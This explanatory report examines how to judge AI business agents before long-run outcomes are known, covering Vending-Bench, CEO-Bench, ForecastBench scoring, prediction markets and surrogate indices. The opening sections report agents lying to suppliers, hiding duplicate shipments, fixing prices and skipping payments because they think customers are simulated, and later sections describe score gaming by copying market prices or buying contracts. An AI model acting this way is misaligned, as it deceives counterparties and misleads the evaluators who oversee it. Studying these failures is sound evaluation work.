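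The balance shows little about how an agent earned it. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol, whose balance was 93% of Astra's, lied to suppliers, kept goods they hadn't charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. The lab counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number.

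Honest behavior sometimes accompanied low scores but did not necessarily cause them. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 fixed prices with competitors but showed none of the deception seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and it earned much less than they did. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. These mistakes alone could explain its low balance.

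### When the agent knows it is in a simulation

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about a payment it owed: "I could reasonably skip [paying] it since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This makes it hard to predict how Fable 5 would treat real customers. It might pay them because they are real, or it might have used the simulation as an excuse and would skip paying real customers too.

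Suspicion can also make an agent too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' description of Fable 5.2's twelfth-place result. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, that customer complaints were test questions and that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales.

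That knowledge could be very valuable, because an agent that knows the formula for how customers respond to prices only needs to estimate the numbers in it, while a real shopkeeper has to discover the relationship itself. Fable 5.2's rank suggests that it gained little from this, or that its caution lost it more money than the knowledge earned. Either way, its balance partly measures how it reacts to being tested, which wouldn't be a factor in a real launch.

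### Rules that an agent can't persuade

Language models that play suppliers may also be easier to persuade than real suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda, then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. Real suppliers sometimes believe a bluff too, but they can ask for an invoice, and they know roughly what competitors charge. The lie might therefore have produced less profit with a real supplier.

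Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) use explicit rules for almost everything in the *CEO-BENCH* simulator, partly because a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

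The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a minimum acceptable quality at each price and subscribes if the product exceeds it. The agent can't see these thresholds or how satisfied customers are, so it has to infer them from subscriptions, cancellations, support requests and simulated social media posts. For each group, the expected number of new prospective customers on a given day is roughly

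reputation × room left in the market × season × social media reaction × demand surge × (advertising + word of mouth)

Because the factors multiply, an agent whose reputation falls by half gets half as many prospects from the same advertising. Unresolved problems lower the quality that customers perceive, dissatisfied customers damage the company's reputation, and the damage can spread to related groups. An agent that neglects customers therefore loses money later in the same run. Vending-Bench seems to have had no comparable penalty for the refunds that Opus 5 ignored. Even with such penalties, an agent can still profit from harms that the designers didn't anticipate.

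Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and reported each model's best run. Only three models finished above the starting $1 million in their best run. Four went bankrupt in every run.

| Model or strategy | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
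| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 of 3 |

Reporting the best of three runs overstates what a company should expect from a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. If they count as zero, its average is about $3.8 million, a third of the reported figure. Three runs are too few for a reliable average, but the results differ so much that one run could easily mislead an evaluator in either direction.

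The baseline that beat every model makes no language-model calls while it runs the company. It keeps prices, usage limits and the quality of the underlying AI model fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best. Its success shows that the models missed a fairly simple way to make money, but fixed rules might not beat them in a real market, where nobody can restart the same company repeatedly to find the best settings. Even $15.76 million is far below $2.2 billion, the researchers' rough estimate of the most an agent could earn.

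A cash score also ignores whether the company still has customers. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and then lost all of it around the middle of its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, while Fable 5 still had thousands in the final weeks. Running down the customer base may be sensible if NovaMind closes on day 500, but if the owners want a business that lasts, the score leaves out most of what distinguishes Fable 5's run from the other two.

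### Measuring the projection gap inside a simulator

CEO-Bench also shows that interim figures can be badly misleading. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. An evaluator who scored it at the peak would have ranked it above Opus 4.8. The agents had to forecast their cash balance four weeks ahead every simulated week. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that always went bankrupt.

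The lamp company could test its analyst in the same way. It would pause several hundred simulated launches on day 30, ask the analyst to project the outcome of each, and then run them to month twelve. The results could show whether the analyst tends to be too optimistic, or whether its projections are inaccurate for agents that rely on discounts. With a real launch, the company would have to wait eleven months to compare one projection with its outcome. However, skill may not transfer between the simulated market and the real one, so the test could overrate an analyst who understands only the simulation or underrate one who learned from real launches.

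Some of the gap would also come from settings that have no counterpart in the bicycle market. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from CEO-Bench, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in popular coding tools instead of their own minimal software, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. A company could at least vary such settings and check whether the same agent still ranks first.

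### Agents in real shops

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines, and it based version 2's difficult suppliers and late deliveries on what it learned there. There is much less evidence about whether results in the simulator predict results in real shops, which is what matters for a projection.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is the closest real-world match to Vending-Bench. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic instructed it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, in nearly the same words as Vending-Bench 2. Anthropic says the agent came close to succeeding but failed in curious ways. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In Vending-Bench, ordinary sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week, so regular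 customers can't haggle. A high simulated balance is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle customers who keep asking for discounts.

Futurism reports that an agent running a kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The article contrasts this with Opus 4.6, which turned $500 into about $8,000 in the simulation. But the model and the shop both differ between the two cases, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

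Results from more recent shops don't settle the question either. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about AI companies, reports 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales for Mona, an agent that manages a physical shop for Andon Labs. It also says Mona knowingly lost money on one event to gain exposure. Sales are a poor comparison with a simulated bank balance because an agent can sell a lot at a loss.

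GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in Make Me a Million-Bench, the three-day trial with real money, with an average loss of $89. According to Andon Labs' figures for each business, Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven sales and lost an average of about $203, and Gemini 4 made one sale and lost about $256. The order of the first two matches the simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra also did much better than Fable 5.2. But Astra may have ranked first in the real trial because it spent little, including, by Faisal's account, just $65 per business on advertising.

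Two unrelated rankings of three models will match exactly one time in six. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120. None of the comparisons above is a proper test, which would run the same five or more agents several times in both a simulated shop and a real one, with the same instructions and starting money.

The real shops are also weak evidence of whether misconduct carries over from simulation, because people were watching. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a network small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. In the simulated arena, an agent that wrote to management got an automatic reply saying its report "may or may not be acted upon". The rules of Make Me a Million-Bench required easy refunds. An agent that ignores simulated customers could therefore behave well in a supervised shop without showing the company how it would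 behave unsupervised.

### Training inside a simulator

Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench use simulators to test agents. A company could also use a simulator to train agents, with the final balance as the reward. It could score every attempt without waiting for real outcomes, but over thousands of attempts the agents could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *World Models* (2018), using a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network to predict what happens next in the game, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions and tested it in the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the predictions were.

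| Temperature of the simulator | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent's simulated score was almost perfect, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. The simulated monsters never fired, so the agent could score well without learning to dodge. In other attempts, the agent found ways of moving that made simulated fireballs vanish as they formed, which was impossible in the real game.

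More randomness helped because a trick that depended on one exact prediction no longer worked reliably. It also made the game harder to survive in the simulator, so the simulated score fell while the real score rose. Beyond a certain point, adding randomness lowered the real score too. The simulator with the highest simulated score in the table had the lowest real score, and a company would make the same kind of choice if it picked its simulator by the profits agents earned in it.

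In the lamp example, the equivalent of the vanishing fireball might be a simulated supplier that accepts any claim about a competitor's price. Opus 5.5 found a claim that worked, and no one has reported that it trained with that supplier. An agent that did train there would receive a higher reward each time the claim worked, so it would probably make the claim more often. The company could vary the model that plays the supplier, or replace the model's decisions with rules about cost and demand, as CEO-Bench does. It could also hide the agent's unsupported claims from the simulator, as RLHS does.

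The company can also build several simulators and reduce the reward wherever their predictions disagree. This discourages the agent from strategies that none of them can predict well, such as selling the lamp only through a new kind of shop. The penalty fails when all the simulators make the same mistake. If they are all fitted to the same fifty past launches, and none of those launches included a daily discount email, they may all predict that customers who get one will keep buying. The agent would then avoid the penalty even though there is no data on daily emails.

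## Market prices and crowd forecasts as temporary answers

Traders may know things that past launches don't show, such as a competitor's plans, and they lose money when they are wrong. So on day 30 the company could open a market in a contract that pays $1 if the lamp makes a profit within the year and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at $0.60, that price is a projection of roughly a 60% chance of profit.

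The company can score the launch agent on this price, so that the agent's score rises whenever the price does. It can also grade a forecasting agent by how close its probability comes to the price. Most of the evidence concerns forecasting agents, because the public benchmark ForecastBench originally graded them this way.

### The original ForecastBench rule

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that contains only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some come from data series, such as monthly counts of protests in Niger, and concern dates from one week to ten years ahead. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and can also take years to resolve.

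Each night until these market questions resolved, the benchmark gave the agent a provisional score, the squared difference between its forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast (the site's price or combined forecast). At resolution, the benchmark replaced the provisional score with the Brier score against the real outcome. Karger and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

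Suppose an agent correctly puts the chance of an event at 0.8 while the crowd stays at 0.6. If the agent reports 0.8, its squared error against the crowd is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, whereas copying the crowd gives an error of 0. Against the outcome, reporting 0.8 has the lower expected error, at 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 for copying the crowd.

| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Expected score against the outcome |
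|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Copied, 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |

Settlement therefore favors the honest agent, but only as questions resolve. If a share w of similar questions has resolved when someone reads the leaderboard, the forecast with the best expected score that day is

(1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 0.8

With a tenth of the questions resolved, that is 0.62. The copier stays ahead until half of the questions have resolved, for any two probabilities, as long as the crowd's forecasts don't change. A trainer who used the nightly score as a reward and never settled it against real outcomes would teach the agent to predict the crowd.

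If an agent left a market question blank, the benchmark filled in the crowd forecast from the day the answers were due. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some may find this too generous, but they didn't want agents to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the websites.

The benchmark no longer appears to grade open questions against the crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scoring code and data as of August 2026, describes market scores based on resolved questions only. The price now serves to measure how hard each question was. With f as the forecast, m as the market price on the day forecasts were due and Y as the outcome, the adjusted score is

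(f − Y)² − (m − Y)²

Lower scores are still better, and submitting m scores zero. In the example, the honest forecast averages 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, so the honest agent now gains the 0.04 it used to lose. The agent can't change the market's error by changing its own forecast, so the adjustment leaves it with no reason to misreport.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes waiting for open questions to resolve as the gold standard, but this approach leaves slow questions unscored for years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. An agent could therefore rank high for forecasting next month's events even if it is poor at forecasting a twelve-month profit.

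New models also appear on the main leaderboard only after 50 days. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it takes about that long to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. Even then, according to Dominus's account of the team's own analysis, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

### When a later price can replace the outcome

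The crowd in the example never moved, but real prices do. Let M be the price on some later date when the company grades the forecast f. The expected squared distance is

E[(f − M)²] = (f − E[M])² + var(M)

The agent controls only the first term, so its best forecast is the price it expects on that date, whatever it believes about the event. The table leaves out var(M), which adds the same amount to every forecast.

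| Average later price | Honest forecast of 0.8 | Copied price of 0.6 | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

An agent scored against a later market price does best by reporting its true belief only if it expects the price to move, on average, all the way to that belief. This expectation is reasonable when later traders will know everything the agent knows and more. For example, an agent that reads about a product recall an hour before everyone else can expect the price to reflect the news by the evening. An agent that reasons better than the traders from the same facts can't expect this, because the traders may not reach its conclusion before the outcome is known.

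Market prices become more accurate over time. ForecastBench gives forecasters a price from ten days before the due date. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for that older price and 0.0767 for the price on the due date, about 9% lower. But half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so their answers were already nearly clear. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 0.5. A new product's chance of making a profit is more likely to be in that middle range, where the price is a weaker substitute for the outcome.

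The agent also must not be able to move the price. Suppose the lamp contract trades at $0.50 with few traders. The launch agent takes $600 from its advertising budget and buys 1,000 contracts at an average of $0.60, which pushes the price to $0.70. If the price is its score, the agent has gained 0.20 without selling any more lamps. It could also raise the price with optimistic press releases, since traders can be persuaded as easily as an analyst can.

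A trading agent scored on its unsold contracts has the same opportunity. At the latest price, its 1,000 contracts are worth $700, a paper profit of $100. If the real chance of a profit is still 50%, they will pay out $500 on average, a loss of $100. Counting only cash, as Vending-Bench 2 does, would remove the paper profit, but it would also give the agent no credit for sensibly holding a good position.

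### Seeing a price and being graded on one

An agent can copy a price only if it can see one, but it can have a reason to copy even when the company grades it on outcomes. The company therefore has to decide separately whether to show the agent the price and whether to grade it on prices or outcomes.

| | Graded on a later price | Graded on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees today's price | Copying scores well if the price stays put | Copying does about as well as the market |
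| Agent sees no price | Agent tries to guess the price | Agent has to forecast the event |

ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard allows agents to see market prices. In October 2025 its best language model on market questions was GPT-4.5, although several newer models had joined by then. Houtan Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 led because it stayed close to the prices in its instructions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and a median deviation of half a percentage point, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying the current price, which was usually available online, would have been a better shortcut than copying the older one in the instructions. The team's Baseline leaderboard withholds prices and outside tools, so models there have to make their own forecasts.

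ForecastBench also measures the value of the price directly, by running its own models on the same questions with and without it. Results are given on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In Dominus's analysis, the models scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made it less accurate on balance.

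A high correlation with the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. People use prices too. The human forecasters on ForecastBench saw them, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." For a company that wants to know what an agent adds, the adjusted score is more useful than the correlation, because an agent that only repeats the market's current price scores zero on it.

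### Almost nobody beats the price

Dominus applied this test to 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None did significantly better once the analysis corrected for the number of tests, which it had to do because a few of several hundred entries will beat the market by luck.

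Only two entries came close: a system from Cassi AI, with an average adjusted score of −0.0220, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, with −0.0173. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Tested alone, each entry was significantly better than the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these separate tests are fair because other people had singled out both entries beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which had attracted attention because of its rank on the same leaderboard.

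The due-date price is a demanding standard because it is ten days newer than the price the forecasters were given. But old information explains only part of the shortfall. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 would have done at least as well by submitting the price they were given, unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same benchmark.

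Published scores can also change when the forecasts have not. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their margin over the market stayed the same. The index fell because it includes the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which had risen.

If so few systems can beat the market price, the price is a good enough temporary answer for identifying poor forecasters. It is much less useful for finding an agent that is better than the market, because that agent's better forecasts look like errors until the questions resolve.

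### The dispute over parity with the best humans

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also become the first identified AI system to rank above them on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal skill but also with a modest gap. The institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the comparison relied on extrapolation.

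Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems kept improving while the human forecasts stayed frozen. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone, with little updating, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but the objection is sound. The human entry rests on 57 resolved market questions from one day in July 2024, none of which the AI systems answered. Comparing the two by their margins over the market assumes the market was equally hard to beat in both periods.

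Good Judgment also complained that the announcement did not address copying, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. An agent that does this could match superforecasters on questions with a liquid market but be of little help with the lamp, which has no market until the company opens one.

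More recent evidence, which does not depend on the 2024 forecasts, supports parity between bots and human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

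*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how well this carries over to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as the lamp's profit *if* the company keeps the current agent. Market prices for conditional forecasts can mislead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. A market could correctly forecast more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure saves lives. Likewise, if the company keeps only agents whose early orders look good, a high price for "profit if kept" may reflect those orders rather than the agent's skill.

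### Paying by a better-informed forecast

An honest forecaster scored badly when graded against ForecastBench's crowd forecast if the crowd didn't know what the forecaster knew. Some payment schemes are designed to avoid this by grading each forecast against another that should be better informed.

A *proxy scoring rule* replaces the outcome in a proper scoring rule with a combined forecast, such as the average of everyone's forecasts. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and explains when this can work. Each forecaster has to believe that the average is a better estimate of the truth than their own forecast, and everyone else has to be honest. Even then, the incentive to be honest is imperfect, because a forecaster who alone knows that the lamp's switch fails in cold weather will expect the average to miss this and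 will score better by moving toward the average.

Proxy scores have helped to identify good forecasters. Lehmann describes a method much like the original ForecastBench rule, which scores forecasts on open questions against a proxy and forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes. Researchers applied the method to two past tournaments. Its scores predicted forecasters' eventual accuracy better than their record on resolved questions did, especially early on, when few questions had resolved. The proxy part worked very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other. The researchers calculated these scores afterward, so the forecasters had no reason to try to raise them, but an agent being trained on such scores would.

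Paying people based on a proxy for the real outcome also worked in an experiment with 1,284 people. Those told to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid on real outcomes, and more accurate than those with no such incentive. They may have made an honest effort because they assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth. In a different experiment, players paid for matching one another in a simple repeated game soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. Copies of one AI model might coordinate like this without communicating, since they tend to give the same answers.

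Srinivasan and colleagues designed their *self-resolving market* for questions whose answers may never be known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast r standing in for the truth. A forecaster who moves the market from q₀ to q receives

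r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

A forecaster who moves the market from 0.60 to 0.80 scores about +0.04 if the final forecast is 0.75, and about −0.10 if it returns to 0.60. A forecaster who repeats the previous forecast scores zero.

The final forecaster has seen your forecast and at least k later ones. If everyone is honest, you should expect the final forecast to equal your own belief on average, for the same reason that a good forecast doesn't drift. You could still try to gain by exaggerating, since the final forecaster learns from your forecast, and a confident forecast that matches a confident ending pays more than a cautious match. The k later forecasts limit this. The most by which a false forecast can shift the final one, in expectation, is

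¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence a forecaster might see, and δ is the least that each forecaster's evidence reveals about the answer. If every forecaster has one independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time, then η is 0.3 and 1 − δ is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917. In that case, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the shift below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149 later forecasters.

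The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, indifferent to risk and in agreement about the odds before they see any evidence. It also assumes that different evidence leads to different beliefs, that every forecaster has some minimum amount of evidence, and that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Independence is the hardest assumption to meet with AI agents. If all 45 later forecasters are copies of one model reading the same news, they add little to the first copy's forecast.

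Even with these assumptions, honesty is only one equilibrium, meaning that it is each forecaster's best choice if the others are honest too. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge other equilibria, including one where everybody gives the same forecast regardless of the evidence. Everyone's payoff is then zero because nobody improves on anybody else's forecast, which makes this equilibrium unattractive, but forecasters could still end up in it.

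Lehmann has a more basic objection to a simpler design, an ordinary market that closes at a random time and pays the closing price. Such a market is "a bubble without a fundamental value", because nothing ties the price to the real event. If traders expect others to keep paying $0.90 for the lamp contract, buying at $0.85 makes sense even if the lamp is certain to lose money. People might still trade honestly because they prefer telling the truth, but that preference would be a weak basis for a market of trained agents.

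Experiments haven't settled whether this happens. In one, people traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and markets that paid the closing price were as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have understood how their market differed. In another, with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions they were no better than chance. Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests of their proposed payment rule, which neither experiment used.

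The lamp's profit will be known in a year, so the company doesn't have to depend entirely on other forecasts. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when it has only some chance of being applied. The company could pick a tenth of its forecasts at random, pay for those based on their outcomes at month twelve, and pay nothing for the rest. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 would still do best by saying 0.8. If the company also paid for the other nine-tenths based on their distance from a price stuck at 0.6, the agent's best answer would fall to 0.62.

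## Early measurements as predictors of the long-run result

A company without a market can forecast the year's profit from early measurements, such as first-month sales and repeat buyers, based on what followed similar first months in the past.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers call an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome a *surrogate*. In a cancer trial, for example, tumor size can stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one forecast. Their method needs two sets of data. In records of past cases, researchers can see both the early measurements S and the late outcome Y. In a new experiment, they can see S and who received the treatment, but Y hasn't happened yet. The past cases provide the index:

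index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

The estimated long-run effect is the average index of the treated cases minus the average index of the untreated ones. In a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in predicting Y, then adding up the results. The full method also adjusts for characteristics known before the treatment.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but the method needs two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that once S is known, also knowing whether a case received the treatment does not help predict Y. This requires the treatment to affect Y only through S. *Comparability* means that S still predicts Y as it did in the past cases.

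Suppose 60% of past launches with many repeat buyers in the first month made a profit, compared with 20% of the others. The company tests a new mounting guide in a random half of its launches. The guide raises the share of launches with many repeat buyers from 30% to 50%. The index therefore rises from 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, a gain of 8 percentage points.

Now suppose the agent pays for the guide by fitting a cheaper battery that fails in month nine. This lowers the chance of profit by 15 points whatever happened in month one, so surrogacy fails. Or suppose the battery is fine, but a rival has started selling a better lamp and early repeat buyers soon switch to it. Comparability then fails, because launches with many repeat buyers now make a profit only 30% of the time.

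| | Chance of profit without the guide | Chance of profit with the guide | True effect | Effect according to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 32% | 40% | +8 | +8 |
| Cheaper battery (surrogacy fails) | 32% | 25% | −7 | +8 |
| New rival (comparability fails) | 23% | 25% | +2 | +8 |

Comparability can fail without distorting a comparison between two options. If the rival had lowered every launch's chance of profit by 10 points, each launch's projection would be 10 points too high, but the guide's effect would still be 8 points.

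Surrogacy can also fail without a side effect like the battery's. If cities with many cyclists have both more repeat buyers and more profit, past data will overstate what an extra repeat buyer is worth. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which a change makes loyal subscribers much more active and those likely to cancel slightly less active. Overall activity can then rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to hidden common causes like these.

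The company can't detect any of these failures on day 30. Athey and colleagues prove that the method's assumptions can't be tested with the data it uses. Testing them requires an experiment whose long-run outcomes are already known.

### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues used such an experiment from GAIN, a California job-training program in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly offered the program to 4,405 welfare recipients and withheld it from 1,040, then followed both groups for 36 quarters. The program raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. To test whether they could have found this sooner with the index, Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to later employment.

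| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result. The average effect over those six quarters was nearly double that result, because the program's benefits faded later. The index was similarly accurate for earnings, with an estimated gain of $239 a quarter compared with a true gain of $249.

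But someone using the index at the time wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. The economists checked both assumptions against the hidden data. Surrogacy looked reasonable at six quarters, but comparability failed because people in Riverside worked less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. The index may have stayed accurate because a similar shortfall in both groups largely cancels out. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the precise estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

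### Two hundred tests at Netflix

We can't tell from one training program how often the method works. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested it on 200 Netflix experiments in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The experiments compared 1,098 changes to the service's personalization algorithms with the existing versions. The researchers used the first 14 days of a daily measurement to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

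The two agreed about 95% of the time, but about 79% of the 63-day results showed no statistically significant effect, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The test of launch decisions is more informative. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none proved significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit. The researchers argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable if shortening tests lets Netflix run at least 53% more tests.

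Netflix's problem was easier than the lamp's because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63 days being averaged, while a month is about 8% of a year. Netflix was also adjusting an existing product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who agreed that the early value of the long-run measurement is often hard to beat as a predictor, but listed new products among the exceptions.

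The experts also thought effects rarely change sign over time, except in cases such as pricing and content quality. When Facebook switched off some quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. An agent launching a lamp chooses the lamp's price and the quality of its advertising, so it works in the areas where early effects are most likely to reverse.

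The index can still be much better than raw early results for choosing actions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a rule based on the index detectably beat existing practice, but rules that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix judges an early measurement by the decisions it would have produced. Netflix researchers applied several launch rules to 123 past tests and estimated how much each would have improved the long-run measurement. Netflix then adopted a new early measurement that did better than the old one.

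### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that these can develop into a dangerous loss of rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack patients. It first confirmed that a drug suppressed their extra beats, then randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo.

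The trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covers two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs had improved the early measurement, the count of extra heartbeats, in the same patients they went on to harm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that doctors attributed the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts, and cautions against applying the result to all heart disease. For these patients, the count was a poor surrogate for survival because the drugs affected survival in a way it didn't capture.

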